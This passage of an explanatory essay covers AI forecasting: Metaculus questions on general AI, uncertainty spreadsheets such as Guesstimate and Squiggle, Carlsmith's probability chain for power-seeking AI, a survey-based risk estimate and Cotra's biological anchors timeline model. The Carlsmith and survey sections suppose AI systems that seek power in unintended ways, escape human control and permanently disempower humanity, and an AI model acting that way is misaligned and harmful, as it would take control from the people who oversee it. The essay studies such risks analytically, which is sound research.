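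niplav reports in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* that forecasts on the same question became more accurate as its resolution approached, both on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a similar site. It was unclear whether questions with longer horizons were harder than those with shorter ones on Metaculus, but on PredictionBook they were not. Neither site has existed long enough to show how accurate 30-year forecasts are.

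### What counts as general AI

The question about weakly general AI asks when one system that meets four criteria will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The system has to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine understands what a pronoun refers to;
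- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after a limited amount of play.

The AI must be a single system rather than a set of separate programs. It must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game.

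The question about the first general AI system has stricter criteria. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio files, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. The system must also have general robotic capabilities. It needs to pass only one such Turing test, as long as Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

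By November 2025, the Metaculus community's median date for the first weakly general AI system was November 12, 2027, according to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Earlier that year, it was April 2027. On July 26, 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed August 23, 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters. The same list showed October 2032 for the first general AI system, with about 1,900 forecasters.

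From November 2025 to July 2026, a span of about eight months, the median date for weakly general AI moved about nine months later. The expected wait therefore stayed at roughly two years, even though AI systems improved quickly. One possible reason is that nobody is trying to meet the criteria. A company could probably train a model to handle the exam, the pronoun test and the video game, but it would gain little, and someone would also have to organise the Turing test.

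The two medians may also come from largely different forecasts. Nearly 300 people joined between the two dates, so even if nobody else updated, the November forecasts together would have only about 3% of the weight in July. Returning forecasters may well have entered similar curves, but we can't tell from the medians alone whether anyone changed their mind.

The full distribution from November 2025 is stranger than its median:

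| Point on the curve | Date |
|---|---|
| Lower quartile | December 12, 2025 |
| Median | November 12, 2027 |
| Upper quartile | June 22, 2032 |
| After January 4, 2200 | 1.8% |

Almost a quarter of the probability was on dates in the past or the next few weeks. Some of it may have come from people who thought an existing system met the criteria and the question would resolve to an earlier date. Some probably came from the sliders, because a user who centres a symmetrical curve on November 2027, with quartiles two years either side, puts 25% before November 2025 whether or not she means to. The community gave 0.2% to dates before March 27, 2020, where the range begins, and the storage rules require half of that.

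The Uncertain Future had the same problem with the years before 2010, and the effect here is similar. If we remove that quarter and rescale the rest, the median moves from November 2027 to about March 2030, assuming that the probability between the old median and the upper quartile is spread evenly. People who quote the published date as the one by which weakly general AI has an even chance of arriving may therefore be two years too early.

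Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions, mostly for play money, has a small market called *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It copies Metaculus's criteria for the harder question and has shown an expected date in 2036. This can be consistent with Metaculus's date of October 2032, because Manifold displays a mean and Metaculus a median.

### Disputes over the criteria

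The Turing test is probably the hardest of the four criteria for weakly general AI to meet, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. A judge might identify the AI just by asking for something that the AI company's terms of service forbid and seeing which participant refuses, although the company could remove those restrictions for the test. The Loebner competition has not taken place since 2019. Metaculus says it will try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent, so someone would have to decide what counts as equivalent.

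The limit on SAT exams causes a different problem. Current models have very likely been trained on more than ten such exams, and companies have little reason to disclose exactly what is in their training data. A model could therefore be far better at mathematics than the question requires and still not qualify.

Critics conclude that forecasters who expect these criteria to be met in two or three years haven't read them closely. Another explanation is that the forecasters expect the administrators to interpret the criteria generously. Either way, the median reflects both what forecasters believe about AI and how they expect the administrators to apply criteria written several years earlier.

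Other critics argue that we would learn little from even a clear resolution. A system could pass these four tests without being dangerous or economically important. Another could transform the economy by automating all office work, yet fail the harder question because it can't control a robot. The best reply is that any precise question has this defect. The LessWrong thread left AGI undefined, and its participants turned out to be forecasting different events. With fixed criteria, readers can at least see what the date refers to and adjust it if they care about something else.

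Metaculus has several ways to deal with questions that turn out to be unclear or flawed. Administrators can clarify the wording, though they try to avoid this when it would hurt existing forecasters. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and since April 2023 they have been able to "annul" it if the facts are clear but the question is flawed. For questions that might rank among the top 1% in importance, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to decide how the question resolves. This makes a definite answer more likely, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgement as well.

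Nobody gets a score for an annulled or ambiguous question, so a user who wants points should forecast as if the question will resolve. If she thinks that early AI systems will cause a dispute that gets the question annulled, while later ones will clearly pass, she maximizes her expected score by forecasting a later date than she actually expects.

### Waiting decades for a score

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and the score for any time after an early resolution is zero. Suppose a question on general AI opens in 2020 and is scheduled to close in 2060, but the AI arrives in 2028. A forecaster who scored +100 throughout those eight years receives 8/40 of that, or +20. If she started forecasting in 2026, she receives +5.

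Without this rule, forecasters could exploit the timing, though it looks unfair to people who correctly expected AI early. The Scores FAQ describes an employee who has a 20% chance of losing his job this week and, if he survives, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. If Metaculus averaged his score only over the time before he was fired, his honest forecasts would earn +36 on average. He could get +68 by saying 99% at first and 5% afterwards, since the question can only resolve early if he is fired. When the remaining weeks count as zero, the honest forecasts earn +56 on average and the exaggerated ones +48.

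Forecasters can expect to score best under the scoring rule by reporting what they believe, but the rule doesn't make the reward large. A few points in 2028 or 2060 are a weak reason to spend an afternoon on a forecast, especially for someone who thinks that general AI would make points on a website irrelevant. Kokotajlo raised much the same objection to betting on AGI. A forecaster could earn more points, and sooner, by spending the afternoon on ten questions that close next month.

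Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* replies that Metaculus users, like Wikipedia editors, care about more than points and prizes. It says they also want to be right, to learn and to contribute to a public resource. This may be true of many of them, but an interesting forecast can satisfy these motives as well as an accurate one, and when a forecast gives a date in the 2040s, readers can't yet tell whether it is accurate or only interesting.

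A stronger reply is to select forecasters by their record on short-range questions and ask them about the distant future. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a Metaculus project that did this for 30 global statistics over the next 100 years. The project held a public tournament open to the site's more than 2,000 forecasters and drew a separate group from the most accurate 2%. The organisers treated both accuracy and clear reasoning as essential, so readers can judge the reasoning before the outcomes are known. It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting a few months ahead carries over to decades, and only long-range questions can test this directly.

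Abandoned forecasts are another problem on long questions. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically unless its owner renews it, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. That is about five weeks for a question open for a year, but four years for one open for 40 years. On long questions, old forecasts therefore lose influence mainly through the recency weights, as long as new people keep forecasting. If interest fades, the newest forecasts may be years old and still get most of the weight.

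## Guesstimate, Squiggle and the multiplication of uncertain risks

Metaculus users forecast one quantity at a time, but many questions about AI depend on several uncertain quantities that a forecaster has to add or multiply. Guesstimate is a web spreadsheet for these calculations. A user enters a range in a cell instead of a single number, and the program carries the uncertainty through every formula that uses the cell. Gooen (2015) announced the first public version in *Guesstimate*. He built the program partly for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Their estimates often have several very uncertain inputs, but they rarely calculate how uncertain the result is.

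### Ranges in formulas

To enter an uncertain number, the user types the two ends of a range with "to" between them, such as "5 to 500". According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, the program can turn this range into a normal, a lognormal or a uniform distribution. For the normal and the lognormal, the range is a 90% interval. For the uniform, it contains all the possible values, each equally likely, so 4 and 501 are impossible. The user can also type a proportion. Typing "1 of 5" produces a beta distribution centred around 0.2, and "200 of 1000" produces a much narrower one around the same value.

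Guesstimate multiplies two cells by Monte Carlo simulation, with 5,000 draws from each, according to its FAQ. Cells that the user fills in separately are independent. If she expects two quantities to be high or low together, she can make both depend on a third cell.

For most estimates, 5,000 draws are enough. The mean of a single lognormal "5 to 500" has a standard error of about 3.5%. But if a user multiplies four such ranges, the standard error of the mean rises to about 71%, because a few very large draws make up most of the total. The median of the same product has a standard error of about 5%.

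### What "to" means in each tool

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which now runs Guesstimate, also develops Squiggle, a small programming language for distributions. In Squiggle, writing "to" between two numbers creates a lognormal with those numbers as the ends of its 90% interval. In Guesstimate, the result depends on which of three distributions the user selects. In January 2016, a critic in the discussion of *Introducing Guesstimate, a Spreadsheet for Things That Aren’t Certain* complained that the program treated everything as normally distributed. Guesstimate added lognormals that April, according to its *4/5/2016 Updates* (2016).

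The difference matters when the uncertain quantity is a probability. Suppose a user thinks each of four steps towards a catastrophe has a probability between 10% and 90%, so she types "0.1 to 0.9" four times and multiplies the four distributions.

| Distribution | Mean of one step | Chance that a step exceeds 100% | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 2.0% | 6.25% |
| Uniform | 50% | 0% | 6.25% |
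| Lognormal | 37.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The lognormal's median is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30%, although the user probably had about 50% in mind. If she doesn't know which distribution the tool uses, her risk estimate can change by a factor of three when she copies the same text from one tool to the other. Neither the normal nor the lognormal suits a probability, because both allow values above 100%, which a beta distribution does not.

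The means in the last column can be calculated without a simulation. *Making better estimates with scarce information* describes a Squiggle model that multiplies fuel cost per mile by trip length and gives an expected cost of $49.18. Multiplying the two means gives the same answer. The post states this rule for normal and lognormal distributions, but it holds for independent distributions of any shape.

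Division is different because, if X is lognormal, the mean of 1/X is larger than 1 divided by the mean of X, by a factor of e^(σ²). For "5 to 500" that factor is about 7. Someone who divides the research still needed by the research done per year, using only a best guess for each, can therefore badly underestimate the mean wait.

Some calculators avoid simulation. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Risk Guesstimation from Factor Ranges* multiplies the geometric means of each factor's lower and upper limits. If a user sets any lower limit to zero, the result becomes zero, whereas Guesstimate's lognormal distribution accepts only positive limits.

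### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, broke down the risk of an AI catastrophe into a chain of probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers a scenario in which, by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
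2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
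6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the product is exact even if the steps are not independent. The Uncertain Future required them to be independent. Carlsmith gave the first three steps 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to 20.8%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so he must have given the last three steps together about 25%.

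By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%. A product of six numbers roughly doubles if each rises by only 12% of its value, so that 65% becomes 73%, 80% becomes 90% and 40% becomes 45%. He called his estimate "highly-unstable" and said he had also experimented with a rough Guesstimate model, which drew each step's probability from a range.

### The inputs to "Dissolving AI Risk"

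In 2022, a grantmaker called the Future Fund held an essay contest about its views on AI. It had put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents AGI, and said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would greatly change its plans. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, reported a best estimate of about 1.6%.

Its author, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong and two related websites, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain but assumed that someone had already invented AGI. They also included a new step, because the contest was about AI that escapes human control, not AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

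| Step, given the ones above | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to cause great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
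| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer to a direct question about the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages in this table are *geometric means of odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 99% to odds of 99. To average n forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For 50% and 99%, this gives odds of √99, or about 9.95, which corresponds to 91%. The ordinary average of the two is 74.5%.

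The economist argued that multiplying six averages hides the uncertainty about each step, so a program instead chose a respondent at random for each question and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% came from the geometric mean of all the products' odds.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to explain why astronomers see no alien civilisations. If there is a 50% chance of ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is five billion, but it would not be surprising to find none.

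In a chain of probabilities, a high probability can't make up for a very low one. Six steps of 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of those steps is changed to 10% and another to 100%, the product falls to about 1.3%.

### Four steps with a known answer

Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and a forecaster thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the four are independent, there are five possible levels of risk:

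| Steps at 0.9 | Chance of this case | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.81% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 7.29% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65.61% |

The median risk is 0.81%. The mean is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, almost eight times as high. About two thirds of the mean comes from the one case in 16 where all four steps are at 0.9. The geometric mean of odds is 0.88%, close to the median.

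Now suppose the probabilities of the four steps are either all high or all low, for instance because each depends on how hard it is to control AI. The risk is then either 65.61% or 0.01%, with equal probability, and the mean is 33%. The forecaster is as uncertain about each step as before, but the mean has risen more than fivefold. The geometric mean of odds rises only to 1.4%. The median is not very informative here, since half of the cases are near zero and half are near two thirds.

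### Objections to the 1.6%

Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the geometric mean. The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as betting odds it considered fair, and fair betting odds depend on the ordinary mean. Suppose a bet wins $80 or loses $20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet has an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which implies an expected loss of $11, so someone who relied on it would wrongly turn the bet down.

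A related objection is that the 1.6% is inconsistent with the essay's own simulation, which implied a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be as low as 1.6%.

The economist replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, but accepted that there was a case for the ordinary mean. They cared more about the shape of the distribution than about any single average. One commenter sensibly suggested using the geometric mean of odds to combine people's overall forecasts, and the ordinary mean to combine models of which only one can be right. The commenter cited two large tests in which the geometric mean of odds did better than the ordinary mean.

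Other readers objected that the answers were not independent. One imagined two people estimating the probabilities of six steps, the first giving every step 10% and the second giving every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%. If either person might be right about everything, the average is 47%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most of the resulting combinations are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, a view neither person holds.

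The economist called this the strongest argument against the method. The survey answers were more correlated than they would be by chance, but the economist thought the correlation was too weak to overturn the result. At a reader's suggestion, the economist then multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, without mixing answers from different respondents.

| Calculation from the same survey | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
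|---|---|---|
| Average each step first, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The table shows that assuming independence explains little of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. Keeping each person's answers together raises the geometric figure only to 2.3%, while switching to the ordinary mean raises it to 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. If the answers are independent, the ordinary mean is the same whether it is taken before or after the multiplication, apart from the effects of random noise and a few missing answers. The 18.7% was also a poor starting point, because the geometric mean of odds exaggerates the high probabilities that respondents gave to most steps.

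The 1.6% also depends on a few extreme answers. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

It is harder to settle whether the correlation is an error or a real feature of the risk. Some people may be optimistic about everything, in which case mixing their answers could cancel out a bias. But if AI turns out to be hard to control, it will probably be both hard to align and hard to stop. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects public estimates of the risk from 0% to almost 100% and distinguishes people who see AI as a controllable tool from people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. That split looks more like the example where all the steps are high or low together. The paper divides the risk into four component probabilities but uses illustrative values for them, for lack of known expert estimates.

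### Which average for which decision

In the example with four independent steps, suppose that a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe but costs 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy. Someone who has to decide today should pay for it, because the mean risk is 6.25%. Someone who looked only at the median of 0.81% would wrongly reject it.

If she can first find out which steps are at 0.1 and which are at 0.9, she should pay only when at least three are at 0.9, which happens in 5 of 16 cases. Her expected cost, including the small risks she accepts in the other cases, falls from 5% to about 1.9% of the possible loss, so she should be willing to spend up to 3.1% of that loss on the research. The economist's main advice to grantmakers is to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. This advice follows from the spread and does not depend on the 1.6%.

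The spread also affects what she should study. If all four steps are high or low together, studying any one is enough, but if they are independent, she may have to study several.

She can use the median to predict what such research is most likely to find. In the independent example, there is a 69% chance that it will put the risk below 1%. This is useful for planning, but it doesn't justify acting as though the research had already found a risk that low.

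The essay treated each of its 5,000 products as a possible world with its own level of risk, but the survey did not ask about possible worlds. A respondent may give a step 50% because she thinks its outcome is pure chance, or because she thinks it is either almost certain or almost impossible and doesn't know which. Research could move her estimate far from 50% only in the second case, but her answer would be the same in both. The spread of the survey answers measures how much 42 people disagree, which may overstate or understate how much research could discover.

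### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Critics of multi-step forecasts argue that almost any event will look unlikely if someone splits it into enough steps. Carlsmith discusses three ways this could have happened in his own report.

People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step will give an event that is sure to happen a probability of at most 53% when the argument has six steps, and at most 28% when it has twelve. To check for this, Carlsmith also wrote versions of his argument with fewer steps, and versions based on the probability that things go well.

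Forecasters may also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. In the example where all four probabilities are high or low together, a forecaster should start with 50%. If the first step happens, she should become 90% confident that all the probabilities are high, so the second step gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The third gets 89% and the fourth 90%, and the product is the correct 33%. If she leaves every step at 50%, she gets 6.25% instead. Conditional probabilities can represent correlated steps correctly, but only if the forecaster updates after each one.

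Finally, a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his estimate is a lower bound, even for catastrophes of this kind.

He replies that a direct forecast has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things need to go wrong. Some events do require many steps, and a possible bias in one method does not make another method better. The economist replied similarly on the forum that critics who believe there are many separate routes to catastrophe should publish a model of them. When the economist merged some steps to leave four, very low risks became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

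The survey gives the critics some support. Respondents' direct answers averaged 23.2%, about ten times the 2.3% average for the products of their six answers (both averages are geometric means of odds). Respondents may have made the mistakes Carlsmith describes, or they may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind when they answered the direct question.

One way to allow for missing routes is to give some probability to the argument being wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) notes that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

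P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In the paper's example, a report gives a risk as one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the risk is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The correction matters less for AI, where estimates are larger, but it can still be large. Suppose someone accepts the 1.6% but sees a 20% chance that the chain leaves out important routes. If she would put the risk at 20% in that case, her total is 5.3%.

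### Flowcharts with a slider at each branch

Some public websites let visitors apply the same arithmetic to a tree of possible futures. On one, the Map of AI Futures, visitors use sliders to set the probability of each question's answers, assuming that events have reached that point. The site multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds up the results separately for good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes. Visitors can click on any point in the tree to see what follows if the world gets there, and can share their settings through a link.

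A tree can include several routes to the same catastrophe, which Carlsmith's chain can't. It is also easy to adapt, because anyone can copy the code and change the questions. But every slider holds a single number, so the charts show how likely each outcome is but not how unsure the visitor is of her settings. If a pessimistic answer to an early question should make her more pessimistic about later ones, she also has to move the later sliders herself.

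The choice of questions can affect the result as much as the slider settings. One visitor's settings gave 8.9% for extinction, 1.1% for a good future and 90% for something in between, while his own beliefs were about 10%, 88% and 2%. He suspected that the map lacked some important paths. The site's developer had planned to let visitors compare their estimates and combine them into a joint forecast, but ran out of time.

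The *Singularity Possibilities Map* takes visitors through about 20 questions to one of 28 scenarios, each with a timeline and a description of how events would affect someone in the visitor's profession. It is closer to the single storylines that The Uncertain Future's developers wanted to replace, because it presents one scenario as the future that the visitor's beliefs imply.

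## The biological anchors model and its public notebook

Flowcharts like the Map of AI Futures show how likely an outcome is, but not when it might happen. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who like Carlsmith was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model that estimates the year when someone could afford the computing needed to train "transformative AI". This term means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took this to mean that world economic growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

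### Computing needed and computing affordable

The model measures computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cotra asked how many it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She treated the human brain as proof that such training is possible, but there is no obvious way to count the operations that "trained" the brain, so she used six counts, which she called anchors. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report. The last column gives Cotra's limit on how far algorithmic progress after 2020 could reduce the computing needed.

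| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Largest saving from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 100-fold |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1,000-fold |
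| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 100,000-fold |

For the neural network anchors, the calculation is

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The first factor is an estimate of the brain's computing power. The number of data points follows from the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values, using measured relationships between network size and data needs. The middle factor is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, but running a company may take years to give one. Cotra could not measure this length for a transformative model, so she split the possible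 values into three ranges.

She then adjusted each count by judgement. For example, the lifetime count came to about 10²⁷ FLOP, but she raised it tenfold, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She gave 5% of the weight to the lifetime anchor, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 65% to the three neural network anchors together, including 30% to the medium-horizon one. She assigned the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

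The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is then

P(t) = sum over the anchors of weight × P(FLOP needed in t ≤ FLOP affordable in t)

A simplified version shows how this works. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with the budget then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected this to double every 2.5 years. By 2043, the budget would be $512 billion and a dollar would buy 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, making 3 × 10³¹ FLOP affordable. Better algorithms would also have cut the median compute requirement for the medium-horizon anchor from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by then. The anchor therefore has an even chance of being affordable in 2043, at about the time the budget reaches the GDP limit.

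The full calculation gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The 10% she had set aside adds nothing in any year, so the curve cannot exceed 90%. Removing it and scaling up the other weights would give 52% before 2050.

### Mixing the anchors

The weights make the result a mixture, the same kind of average that the LessWrong thread used to pool its forecasts. The economist David Roodman questioned this choice in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022). He pointed out that Bayesian reasoning combines two normal distributions for the same quantity into one normal distribution, whose mean is closer to that of the more precise one.

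Suppose the estimated requirement is 10³² FLOP under one anchor and 10³⁷ under another, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. If the two are independent measurements of one quantity, the combined estimate is about 10³⁴·⁵ and is narrower than either, with a standard deviation of 1.06 powers of ten. A mixture of the two keeps both peaks and is much wider.

Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses, and at most one can be right. If so, a mixture is correct, as it is for forecasters who expect different scenarios. However, several anchors use the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so an error in that estimate would shift most of the mixture in one direction.

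### What Cotra published

Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* and shared a folder containing the report, which is more than 200 pages long, and a Python model with its inputs in a spreadsheet. Readers could change the weights, growth rates and limits, and recalculate the curve. Ought also connected the model to Elicit so readers could see the values others had entered for some parameters.

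With shared parameters, two people can find out that they agree about hardware prices but disagree about horizons, as The Uncertain Future's developers had hoped their users would. The link also showed readers other people's numbers before they had settled on their own, and laboratory experiments suggest that people's estimates move towards numbers they have seen.

Cotra warned that many of the inputs were still changing. She asked readers not to share the work in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its main graphs on social media.

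### Which inputs move the date

Cotra named the effective horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. It could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, a far wider range than that of any other input. In the simplified calculation, the probability reaches 50% in 2038 for someone certain of the short horizon, in 2043 for the medium horizon, and in 2049 or later for the long one.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, argues that the choice of anchor matters little. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the model's estimates. This holds for the median under Cotra's weights, but a reader who is confident in one horizon can move the date by a decade, and the curve's width comes largely from differences between the anchors.

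The speed of algorithmic progress turned out to matter more. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. If a reader changes this to a threefold improvement every year, the medium-horizon date in the simplified calculation doesn't move, because better algorithms can reduce the FLOP needed by at most a factor of 1,000. Algorithmic progress reaches that limit in 2040 at Cotra's speed and in 2026 at the higher speed, but in both cases the remaining gap closes only in 2043. If the reader also removes the limit, the date moves to 2032.

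A public calculator can easily mislead in this way. Someone who tests the inputs one at a time would conclude that the speed of algorithmic progress is unimportant, when it is one of two inputs that have to change together. (Cotra's own curve levels off gradually, so the effect in her spreadsheet would be less abrupt.)

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a related problem. He concluded that the model was overconfident because it has a distribution for the FLOP needed but uses single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. It treats the horizon as uncertain by a factor of a billion but the speed of algorithmic progress as known. If the model had drawn the speed and limit of algorithmic progress from ranges, some runs would have ended in the early 2030s, and the early part of the curve would have been higher.

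Some discoveries don't fit the model's inputs. The model bases the size of the network on the brain and calculates the amount of training data from that size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, which showed that smaller networks trained on more data perform better for the same compute. Entering this result into the calculator raises the amount of data a brain-sized network needs and moves the forecast for transformative AI later. Commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) found this odd. One argued that the brain can't double its data without doubling a lifetime, so it may be larger than it would need to be with more data, and a much smaller network might match it.

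### From 2050 to 2040

In that update, Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI to about 2040. She put its probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important change was to the event being forecast. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. Such a model might be smaller, and might need only short-horizon training because code gives quick feedback. She therefore put more weight on the low end of the range.

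She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this in the simplified calculation brings the medium horizon forward by a little over three years. The other changes were judgements that companies would probably invest more in research as AI became profitable, and that deep learning had not stalled.

Only some of these changes can be made by entering a new number in the spreadsheet. The rest alter what the model is supposed to predict or how its parts depend on each other, so a reader could not have reached Cotra's new view just by changing the inputs.

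### The 2020 assumptions and the measurements

By 2025 there was enough data to check the model's inputs. John Crox compared them with figures from Epoch, which tracks AI spending, hardware and algorithms. His results, reported in Astral Codex Ten, concern yearly growth in *effective computing*, which is the computing available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

| Input | Assumed in 2020 | Measured |
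|---|---|---|
| Spending and hardware prices | Growth close to what followed | Slightly faster overall |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3-fold a year | About 3-fold a year |
| Effective computing | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

Effective computing that grows 3.6-fold a year increases about 600-fold over five years, compared with 140,000-fold at 10.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference. Some of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out.

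Cotra's forecast of spending was unusually good. Participants in Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), an online discussion about the report's influence, compared it with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2022. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. In 2020, Cotra had expected it to cost $1 billion in 2025.

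The algorithmic forecast rested mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because many researchers work directly on image benchmarks, while nobody can yet test improvements on transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other and expected many readers to change it.

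Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error, and most of it was already in the source. Halving every 16 months corresponds to a 1.7-fold improvement a year, still far from 3-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks such as AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

When Crox put the measured numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as evidence that the model's structure was sound and that one bad input caused most of the error. The result shows that the model responds sensibly to better data. But its match with today's forecasts is weak support, because the forecasters have seen the same growth figures, and nobody will know whether 2030 is right until transformative AI arrives or fails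 to.

It is also too early to say which horizon was right. Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to get useful feedback in training, while METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds on the grounds that AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative. If training with quick feedback produces models that can work for hours, a short horizon becomes more plausible.

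### Yudkowsky's objection

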